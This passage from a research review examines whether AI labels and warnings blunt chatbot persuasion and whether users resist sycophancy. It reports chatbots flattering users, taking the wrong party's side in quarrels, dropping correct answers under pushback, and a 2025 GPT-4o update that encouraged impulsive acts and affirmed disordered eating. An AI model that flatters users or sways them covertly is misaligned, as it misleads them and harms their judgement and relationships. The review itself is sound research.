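| Gallegos and colleagues | AI wrote the message (compared with no label) | 1% more | 18% less to 20% more |
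| Gallegos and colleagues | AI wrote the message (compared with a human label) | 11% less | 30% less to 8% more |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The content is AI-generated | None | 16% less to 17% more |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 54% less | 35% to 73% less |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against your party | 28% less | 16% to 40% less |
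| Orchinik and Rand | Someone can prompt a chatbot to persuade | 48% less | 37% to 60% less |
| Costello and colleagues | The AI will try to change your mind | 16% less | 56% less to 23% more |

Labels and warnings can differ in their effects because people learn different things from them. Learning that AI wrote a message gives people no particular reason to doubt the argument, but learning that a chatbot has instructions to persuade gives them a reason to look for what it leaves out. After the strongest partisan warning, DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants wrote more and argued back more, and showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also reported more counterarguing when they knew the chatbot's purpose, but no more anger. They reported this after giving their final attitudes, so the reported counterarguing may partly be a result of having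 resisted persuasion.

The conspiracy experiment differs from the others in two ways that might explain its weaker result. First, its participants read that the AI was meant to persuade them, but nothing suggested that it would be biased or deceptive, whereas people in the UK experiment saw that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal. Second, the subject matter was different. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked can be wrong about a fact, and good evidence against that belief is still good evidence when its source is meant to persuade. But when a policy question has decent arguments on both sides, knowing that one side is missing is a good reason to hesitate before changing one's mind.

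A fall in trust is a poor guide to whether people have become harder to persuade. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that a warning about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot without detectably reducing its influence. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced influence, but did not detectably lower trust in AI.

### Whether a tell works like a label or a warning

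Like a label, a word such as "delve" can show readers that a chatbot wrote the text, but it doesn't show the motive behind the message. The label experiments suggest that knowing a chatbot wrote a message does little on its own to make it less persuasive.

Compliments and "it's not X, it's Y" can also look like sales tactics, so they may lead a reader to ask what the writer wants. This would resemble a weak warning, since the reader has to work out the motive herself.

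The sender's apparent identity also matters. If a message comes openly from a campaign, the reader already knows its purpose, so signs of AI add little. But if the same message appears as a comment from a worried neighbour, signs of AI suggest that the neighbour doesn't exist and that somebody is secretly running a campaign. None of the label experiments tested this, because their labels came openly from the researchers. However, the trust penalty seems to be larger when somebody else exposes a writer's use of AI, which gives some reason to expect a larger loss of persuasion too.

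Orchinik and Rand's participants knew they were talking to a language model, and the warning made them think about how someone might have instructed it. If the public came to think this way about chatbots in general, a recognizable writing habit could prompt the same caution without any notice on the screen. Mocking those habits doesn't obviously teach people to think this way, because a person can laugh at em dashes for years without considering who prompted the text or why.

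Timing could make tells weaker than warnings. In all the warning experiments, people read the warning before the chatbot's argument, so they could examine each claim as it came. A reader often notices a tell halfway through a message or after finishing it, when she may already have accepted some of the argument and would have to reconsider it.

### Readers who get neither a label nor a warning

Most readers outside experiments have only the text. Röttger and colleagues measured persuasion under roughly these conditions in June 2026, using political paragraphs from their earlier work on writing assistance. Each of 7,996 UK adults read five paragraphs on different subjects. Two were by people writing alone, two were AI-assisted, and the fifth was a control on an unrelated subject, such as lighthouses. Readers rated their agreement with a related political statement before and after each paragraph.

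The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than the human ones on a 100-point scale. The whole advantage came from pairs of paragraphs in which AI had greatly changed readers' impression of the writer and the text. In those pairs, the AI-assisted version moved readers 2.87 points further. It had no detectable advantage where AI had changed the impression only a little. One might have expected the reverse if readers had been penalising text for not sounding like a person's own words.

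The paragraphs were also about a year old by then. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek had written them in June and July 2025, just as mockery of em dashes and negative parallelism was spreading. The human writers had left more than three-quarters of the AI versions unedited, so many presumably contained those features. After another year of public jokes, readers still found the AI paragraphs more persuasive than human writing. If sounding like a chatbot made them less persuasive, the effect was too small to cancel their other advantages. Their overall advantage may have been larger in 2025, but nobody measured it then.

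Röttger and colleagues' article reports no guesses about authorship, so it can't show whether readers who suspected a chatbot were persuaded less. Gallegos and colleagues asked the unlabelled group who had written the message, but they published comparisons only by label, not by guess. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who compared AI with expert human persuaders, deliberately didn't ask, because most participants took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

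Even if researchers recorded every participant's guess about who wrote a message, they couldn't use the guesses to measure how suspicion affects persuasion, because people who guess "AI" may be warier to begin with. Participants may also guess "AI" because the message failed to convince them. Researchers usually ask about authorship last, so someone who has just rejected an argument can explain the rejection by attributing the argument to AI. People who are good at spotting chatbots may also use them more and be more receptive to what they say, which would hide a real loss of persuasion caused by suspicion.

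Gallegos and colleagues' results show how such sorting can matter. When they excluded everyone who disbelieved a label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew from 1.04 points to 1.82, just short of statistical significance. That could mean the label had a stronger effect on people who believed it, but the exclusion also removed about 11% of the human-label group and only 5% of the AI-label group. If these doubters were hard to persuade anyway, removing them could have widened the gap by itself.

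Suppose that in the human-label group, people who believed the label moved by 11 points and those who doubted it moved by 4. The group's average would be about 10.25, and leaving out the doubters would raise it to 11. That 0.75-point rise would account for almost all the growth in the gap, even if beliefs about authorship had no effect on anyone. The larger gap may still be real, but once the doubters are left out, the random assignment of labels no longer guarantees that the groups are comparable.

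### Persuasion after three years of exposure

Chatbots were still very persuasive after years of public familiarity. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, people in the UK discussed political issues by text with an AI or a human persuader, without learning which it was. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, the AI moved them about 13 points, elite debaters 8.3 and professional canvassers 6.9. The AI outperformed the debaters even though they included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

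In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6p. This suggests that the AI's advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers.

Many participants must have suspected they were talking to an AI, because its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version that wrote about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. People rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it persuaded them 4.2 points less and did no better than the debaters did after extra coaching. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. If seeming more human helped persuasion at all, the gain was much smaller than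 the loss from saying less.

Across the 13 conditions in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That is a correlation, but Costello and colleagues varied the use of facts directly. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, conspiracy belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Halving the length of its replies did not detectably weaken the effect. If most of the effect comes from information, it makes sense that recognising a chatbot as the author reduces persuasion only a little, because the reader still has the information.

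This might suggest that tells do more harm to messages that rely on feeling or on the writer's character, but there is little direct evidence for it. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment compared factual and emotional appeals, and the size of the warning's effect didn't vary detectably across their comparisons. Costello and colleagues found that the conversations lowered belief by about 2 points more for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Even among people with low trust, the conversations lowered belief by 10.7 points compared with a control group.

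Exposure alone may also teach people little. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people advice from a chatbot on a series of reasoning questions. The chatbot had always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot later persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't, they evidently hadn't learned which kind they had, since the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

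The study included only five conversations, all in one sitting, so people might learn more over years of use. But someone who reads a chatbot's argument about housing policy seldom finds out whether it misled her, just as people who accuse writers of using AI seldom find out whether they were right. She can therefore become familiar with a chatbot's style over the years and still not know when to doubt its claims.

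### Why strong effects don't rule out a decline

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could limit itself if people came to dismiss arguments they recognised as AI-generated. They call the evidence for this weak so far, because labelling arguments as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive. Their results show that AI still persuaded people in 2026, but can't show whether recognition had begun to reduce the effect, because the models improved while readers were learning to recognise AI writing.

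Suppose a 2024 model moves readers by 10 points in 2024. By 2026, readers have learned its habits and discount AI text by 30%, so the same text would move them by only 7. A new model that would have moved readers by 14 points in 2024 moves them by 9.8 in 2026. A researcher who tests the current model each year would find 10 points and then 9.8, and would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

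Costello and colleagues' first experiment on conspiracy beliefs used GPT-4 and reduced belief by 10.9 points. Their second used the same basic procedure with GPT-5.2 and reduced it by 14.6 points. These results give no sign that people became harder to persuade, but a better model could have hidden a considerable increase in resistance. The new model also wrote new text, and the two samples differed in political balance.

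When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after a single conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. These results show that the effect of one conversation fades, but they don't show whether reading so much chatbot text has made people harder to persuade with a new message.

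### A repeat with old text

To measure a decline in persuasion, researchers would have to show the same old text to comparable groups in different years. Keeping the text fixed removes the effect of better models. None of the experiments above does this, but materials from several could be reused for it. Gallegos and colleagues have four messages from June 2024 and results from July 2024. They say their findings reflect how Americans engaged with AI in 2024, and they recommend repeating the study. Röttger and colleagues have 800 paragraphs, half of them AI-assisted, with results from June 2026.

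A repeat with only AI text would still be hard to interpret. An argument about drug imports can lose force because the law has changed or because most people have already heard it. Each round needs human-written messages of the same age on the same subjects. If the human messages moved people by 8 points in both years while the effect of the AI messages fell from 10 points to 7, the loss would be specific to the AI text. If both effects fell by 3 points, a change in the topic or the participants would be a better explanation. Each round also needs a control group that reads something unrelated, since people's answers can shift without any message.

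Judging by the precision of Gallegos and colleagues' results, the study would need about 1,850 people for each kind of message in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point loss. That comes to roughly 7,400 people for AI and human text over two years, plus the control groups. Röttger and colleagues' study was already about this size, and each of its readers judged several paragraphs, which gives more precision for the same number of people.

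Comparing people who saw an AI label with people who didn't would help identify the cause of a decline. Nearly everyone who sees the label believes it, so s stays close to 1 in that group every year. If the old AI text became less persuasive only among people who saw no label, the likely reason would be that more of them had come to suspect AI. If it also became less persuasive among people who saw the label, d would have risen, meaning that knowing AI wrote the text reduced persuasion more than before.

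Researchers could also test the effect of chatbot habits by giving half the participants a version with the same claims but without the em dashes, stock words and negative parallelism. The edited version would have to be about as clear and as long as the original, or any difference in persuasion might come from the quality of the writing. Readers in 2028 may also have learned the habits of newer models and forgotten those of GPT-4o. The old text could then become somewhat more persuasive again even if people had grown more suspicious of current chatbots. A third round with newly written text would show whether that had happened, provided the researchers kept the new text and showed it again in later years.

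## Whether flattery loses its effect once users notice it

Flattery differs from the other chatbot habits because it is about the user. A reader who spots "delve" in a report has no stake in the word, but a man whose business plan ChatGPT calls brilliant hopes the plan is good. He may know that chatbots praise everybody and still think he has earned it this time. He is also less on his guard than a shopper complimented by a salesman, because the chatbot isn't obviously selling anything.

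Sycophancy includes praise, such as "Great question!", and agreement, as when a chatbot accepts a user's account of a quarrel or drops a correct answer because the user objects. Nearly all the jokes about sycophancy are about praise, although most of the experiments that found harm were on agreement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

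Users complained within days, often in jokes, and called the behaviour "glazing", slang for excessive praise. In one popular Reddit post, a user reported that ChatGPT had called his plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" genius and encouraged him to invest $30,000 in it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the critics included AI experts and former executives. By 30 April, the blogger Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

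OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions late on Sunday as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on Tuesday, OpenAI called the withdrawn version's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and thanked the people who had spoken up. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The longer account, from 2 May, explains how the update came to be released. In training the model, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests of the new model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial comparing it with the old model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but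 they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The same update pleased the people who tried it and embarrassed OpenAI within a weekend, possibly because a single compliment is pleasant and only a series of them looks suspicious, while users rate one answer at a time. OpenAI similarly said that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Sharing examples probably also helped people notice the flattery. Someone who sees ChatGPT praise a stranger's ridiculous plan has a reason to doubt its praise for her own plan, which she couldn't have learned from her own chats.

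It is also possible that most users never minded the flattery. OpenAI hasn't said what share complained, and even a small fraction of 500 million people could produce many complaints.

### "Great question" and "You're absolutely right"

The jokes continued after the rollback and spread to other chatbots. In July 2025 a programmer filed a bug report against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because it said "You're absolutely right!" about everything. The phrase became a running joke among programmers that summer. On 20 August the animated comedy *South Park* aired "Sickofancy", an episode in which ChatGPT encourages a main character's bad business ideas.

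Reddit users regularly complained in the second half of 2025 that ChatGPT praised their questions. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched the forum r/ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, dated July to December. Users complained of openings such as "Absolutely phenomenal question". One user just wanted an answer to his question about React, a programming tool, but ChatGPT told him it was precisely the kind of question that distinguishes knowing React from understanding it.

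These users could recognise praise by reading it, but they had to test the chatbot to detect undue agreement. One deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Another pretended to be a different person. Others put the same request to Claude or Gemini, or asked the same question in two ways and got opposite answers. Few people are likely to run such tests on an answer they already find sensible.

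Users' memories were not always reliable. One user wrote that the April version of GPT-4o had been objective and that later versions had become too agreeable, but the update that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering also came out in April. The user may have meant the version that OpenAI restored at the end of that month, or may have misremembered.

Some people who noticed the flattery wanted it. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming answers for comfort. Noticing the flattery gives these users no particular reason to discount the answers. About 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy, but the researchers got this figure by counting words in posts they had chosen for mentioning the subject, so it doesn't show how common the concern was among ChatGPT's users.

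### Praise that people know to be empty

Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether praise from a computer still works on people who know it is empty. In their study, 41 people did a cooperative task with a computer. One group received praise they believed reflected their work, a second received praise they knew the computer would give whatever they did, and a third received neutral feedback. Compared with the third group, people who knew the praise was empty were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded much like the people who believed the praise was sincere.

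Chan and Sengupta (2010) studied flattery with an obvious motive. Their participants read advertising from a clothing shop that complimented them on their taste and invited them to shop there. When asked for a considered opinion, people rated the shop lower because its flattery was transparent. Yet their quick, automatic reaction to the shop stayed favourable, and it influenced their later responses more than their stated opinion did. Flattery can therefore still influence people who have recognised it and said so.

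Both findings probably apply to a chatbot's praise. The 1997 experiment tested flattery from a computer, and a chatbot can make its compliments far more specific. Its motive is also harder to see than a shop's, so users will probably discount its praise less. But both experiments measured responses to a limited amount of flattery, and someone who uses ChatGPT at work may read "Great question!" ten times a day. Repetition could weaken the effect, as it does with "only two left" banners. Neither experiment tested agreement, which gives people reasons to think they are right as well as a pleasant feeling.

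### When the chatbot takes the user's side

The main evidence on agreement comes from a team at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on quarrels. The journal version (2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 American participants.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. The models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

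In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to approve or to disapprove of their behaviour. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were, on a seven-point scale, among people who got the approving AI.

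| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one.

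Participants preferred the approving AI, rating its answers 9–15% higher for quality. In the tone-manipulation and live-chat experiments, they trusted it 6–9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They seem to have taken its agreement as a sign of good judgement. In their comments they called it "objective", "fair" and "honest", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving version.

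In the experiment with labels, participants who believed a human had written the reply trusted its author more and rated the reply about 0.6 points higher for quality than those who believed an AI had written it. But the label had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A warm, chatty tone had no detectable effect on those judgements either, so removing the friendly phrases that people make fun of would probably not have reduced the flattery's effect.

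These results come from comparing an approving AI with one that told people they were wrong, so part of each difference may come from the disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did compare an agreeing AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives, and gave both the same instructions on tone. Ibrahim and colleagues, citing this work, say that talking to the agreeing AI lowered people's satisfaction with real social interactions.

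In an experiment described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and "better than average" after talking to an agreeable chatbot, and their attitudes became more extreme and more certain.

### Whether a warning helps

Cheng and colleagues suggested in 2025 that people might stop preferring sycophantic AI once they could see its sycophancy, much as they lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. Some of the same researchers then tested a way to make it visible. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI. A third group also read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth read all of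 this plus a statement that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Both warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Moral trust fell by 0.16–0.18 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11, and people were somewhat less inclined to use it again. But they felt just as understood and validated as people who saw no warning. The banner that said only "AI" had no detectable effect on any of these ratings.

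The warnings had no statistically significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The feeling of being right fell by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations with the shorter warning and 0.09 with the longer one. The precision of Cheng and colleagues' live-chat result implies that one standard deviation was about 1.6 points, so a fall of 0.09 is about 0.14 points. The difference between the approving and disapproving AI was about one point. On this rough calculation, the longer warning removed about a seventh of the effect of sycophancy, and the confidence interval allows for up to about a third. That share would be larger if the effect of sycophancy is smaller when compared with a neutral chatbot.

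The experiment is less conclusive than the paper's title, which says that warnings do not shift the AI's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues decided beforehand that the smallest effect they cared about was 0.15 standard deviations. They tested two warnings on two outcomes, and the results rule out a benefit of that size in only one of the four comparisons, the longer warning's effect on willingness to make amends. The warnings could still have had a modest benefit in the other three, but nothing in the results suggests that they protected people as much as learning that a political chatbot had instructions to persuade them.

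A banner is also a weak substitute for users noticing flattery themselves. If users had come to see the chatbot as a flatterer, their ratings of its objectivity should have fallen by much more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that this one is flattering them. A better test might show each person what the same chatbot told the other side in the quarrel.

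A benchmark result suggests that the demonstration would often be awkward. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side. The model told both parties that they were not at fault in 24.6% of cases with no special instructions, and in 62.7% when instructed to agree and validate as much as possible. A person who asks about her own quarrel sees only one of the two answers, and it may look reasonable.

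### When users meet more or less flattery

Naveed and Fain also tested how people respond to different degrees of sycophancy. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the model: one with no instructions, one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly agreeable, and one told to be extremely agreeable. People rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect, at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the extremely agreeable one. They also found it less satisfying than the others and trusted it less than the version with no instructions.

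The two agreeable versions scored no better than the ordinary one, and not detectably worse, even though the extremely agreeable version was a poor adviser. In a separate test, where a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, that version ended with the right answer only 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 81.9% for the accurate one. People discussing their opinions had little chance to discover this, because there was no right answer for the model to abandon.

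Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, and this rate hardly varied between versions. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. The researchers did not ask whether participants had noticed flattery. With about 50 people per version, they could also have missed moderate differences.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a much larger experiment. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned. Then they either decided without help, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

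With the ordinary chatbot, the choices of people with opposite leanings moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together, even though it gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy alone should have moved them further apart, and 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom the team asked for predictions had expected that result. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, so sycophancy had an effect, but even this version didn't push them detectably further apart than having no chatbot.

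Conlon and Schwardmann think that the information in the chatbot's answers outweighed the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. In a quarrel, a chatbot has much less information to draw on, because its only account of the dispute comes from a user who wants to be in the right. That may be why Cheng and colleagues found harm where Conlon and Schwardmann found a benefit. Cheng and colleagues also compared an approving AI with a disapproving one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot.

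This experiment also roughly tests whether awareness protects people. Some participants named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI tools, but the chatbot's effect on their choices did not differ significantly from its effect on other participants' choices. They knew about the problem in general but may not have noticed it in their own conversations. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did. Experience may have taught them to use the chatbot's information better, or they may already have been good at taking advice.

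### What mockery can and can't protect against

Public mockery of "Great question!" is good evidence that many users recognise crude praise, but not that they have become immune to flattery. The older experiments suggest that empty praise can work on people who know it is empty, and in the newer ones agreement influenced people who described it as fair. A user who has learned to dismiss the first line of an answer may even trust the rest more, because she feels she has already dealt with the flattery, though nobody has tested this.

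Some evidence suggests that obvious flattery can backfire. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which agreement lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because users found the combination inauthentic. Conlon and Schwardmann describe work by Sun and Wang (2026) in which agreement without flattery raised trust. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own study, participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. If users dislike obvious praise, a chatbot that agrees with them without it could be more influential than one that flatters them openly.

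The best argument that recognition protects users is the rollback. Users who noticed the flattery in April 2025 complained, and OpenAI withdrew the model for everyone within about five days of the first release. This protected people who hadn't noticed the flattery, as well as any who had noticed it but were swayed anyway. If one user in fifty recognises a harmful habit and her complaint gets it removed, the other 49 are protected too. Judging recognition only by whether it makes that one user resistant therefore misses much of its value. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, so the complaints may have stopped later updates that the public never saw.

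Users can also partly protect themselves by changing how they ask. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models became more sycophantic as users expressed more certainty. "I am convinced" drew more agreement than "I believe", and a view stated in the first person drew more than the same view attributed to someone else. The Reddit user who pretended to be another person had therefore found a sensible method. It works even for people who are susceptible to flattery, because it changes the answer before they read it.

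However, users only complain about flattery they notice and dislike. The replies that convinced people in Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes came from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released five months before the update that caused the outcry. OpenAI removed the excess by going back to an earlier version, but earlier versions already took the user's side. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini still gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72–80% of the time without being told to, compared with about 50% expected from an even-handed model. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. They suggest that chatbots may already offer about as much validation as people want. If so, users would be most likely to complain again when a developer goes beyond that level, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

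## How writers and developers changed the mocked habits

Complaints about flattery led OpenAI to withdraw a model within days. Mocked words and punctuation disappeared more slowly, and some writers dropped them before developers did.

### Authors stop delving

Scientists seem to have started avoiding "delve" within weeks of hearing that it was a sign of chatbot writing. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.29 million papers posted from January 2018 to December 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before journals publish them. "Delve" and "showcasing" peaked between January and March 2024. From April, "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and other words that Liang and colleagues had just publicised also became rarer. "Significant" and "additionally" kept becoming more common, although ChatGPT overuses them too.

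Geng and Trotta's explanation is that chatbots had given the publicised words a bad reputation. "Significant" is so ordinary in a scientific paper that it makes nobody suspicious. Fewer people had also heard that it was a chatbot word. When Geng and Trotta checked, their own earlier paper naming "significant" had 11 citations, compared with 87 and 58 for the two by Liang and colleagues. (Citations are a poor guide to what people had read on social media, which is where "delve" became famous.)

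An author can avoid these words and still use a chatbot. Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini, a small version of GPT-4o, to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". The model used them less often but didn't drop them completely.

Leiter and colleagues noticed the same decline in late 2024 but thought the likely cause was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May of that year. Geng and Trotta reply that if a new model had caused the decline, the words would have become rarer later than April. The gap between April and May is too short for timing alone to settle the question, because monthly counts fluctuate and OpenAI also updates ChatGPT between named releases.

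But GPT-4o used "delve" only slightly less than GPT-3.5 did. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) compared abstracts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same summaries. "Delve" appeared 19.46 times per million words in GPT-3.5's abstracts and 18.17 times in GPT-4o-mini's, a fall of about 7%. A spot check found no noticeable difference between GPT-4o-mini and the full GPT-4o. Even if every author had switched to GPT-4o on the day it was released, the switch would explain only a small part of the decline.

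*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since updated) provides more evidence, from podcasts that a classifier had identified as unscripted. The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed a similar trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. The gap peaked around mid-2024. By the last six months of data, use had fallen to 15% below the estimate in those podcasts, and to 35% below it in a sample covering all subjects.

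If speakers had just been hearing "delve" less often from a new model, their use of it should have drifted back towards its old level. A fall below that level suggests that people were avoiding the word. The evidence is moderate, since the interval for the 35% estimate runs from 7% to 57% and such estimates probably become less reliable with time. Yakura and colleagues note that the turn coincided with the free release of GPT-4o and growing awareness of "delve" as a tell. They also found that the models' preference for the word weakened markedly only with GPT-5, more than a year later.

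People can pick up a chatbot's word without liking it. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Mockery of "delve" therefore seems to have reversed a habit that people were acquiring without trying.

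### The words that authors kept

Authors kept using some of the words on the lists. In a study of full biomedical papers with data to July 2025, Kousha and Thelwall found that the share containing a form of "underscore" had grown from about 3% in 2022 to nearly 30%. In review articles it was 44%. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found a similar rise in the journals of MDPI, a large open-access publisher, from 0.8% of articles in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025.

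The model explains the use of "underscore" better than the word's reputation does. GPT-4o-mini used it considerably more than GPT-3.5 did, and authors apparently left it in. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that "these findings underscore the importance" sounds appropriate in a paper, while "delve" and "showcase" sound less academic and are easier to replace. An author who knows that "underscore" can be a sign of chatbot writing may also reason that many human colleagues now use it.

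*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how often 20 words that became more common after 2022 appeared in arXiv abstracts and in the papers themselves. Between 2015 and 2025, their share of the text rose from 0.240% to 0.548% in abstracts and from 0.110% to 0.254% in the papers. Authors who wanted to hide a chatbot's help would presumably start with the abstract, because more people read it, but both shares more than doubled at nearly the same rate, so there is no sign that authors edited these words out of abstracts more thoroughly. The combined count could still hide a decline in one or two of the best-known words.

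In engineering journals, the combined use of words associated with chatbots eventually fell. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) tracked 31 of these words in abstracts. Their combined rate reached 58.4 per 10,000 words in June 2025 and dropped to 51.5 by December. Over 2025 as a whole, they were still about twice as common as the trend before ChatGPT had implied.

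From the first half of 2025 to the second, use of "showcase" fell by 34%, "additionally" by 28% and "crucial" by 21%, while use of "robust" rose by 32% and "paradigm" by 78%. "Additionally" had still been rising in arXiv abstracts in 2024. Writers may since have stopped seeing it as an ordinary word and begun to avoid it, or newer models may use it less. Cokyasar can't separate changes in the tools from changes in how authors use them.

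Authors can't avoid a chatbot habit that nobody has pointed out to them. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), newer models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek favour "via" and "beyond" in paper titles. The two words became clearly more common than expected in real titles only from 2025. Few readers would take "via" in a title as a sign that the author had used a chatbot.

Words go in and out of fashion without chatbots, and any word picked for study because it has suddenly become common is likely to fall back a little. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) allowed for this in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*. They sampled 3,000 computer science abstracts a month from 2013 to 2025 and divided the period into nine overlapping three-year windows. In each window, they took the 100 words whose use had changed most unexpectedly between the first and second years and had an AI model sort them into style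 words and topic words.

Many more style words rose and then fell in the window from 2022 to 2025 than in any of the eight earlier windows, while the number of topic words that did so changed much less. Ordinary fashion is therefore an unlikely explanation. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern doesn't show whether authors or developers caused the fall.

### Writers who never used a chatbot

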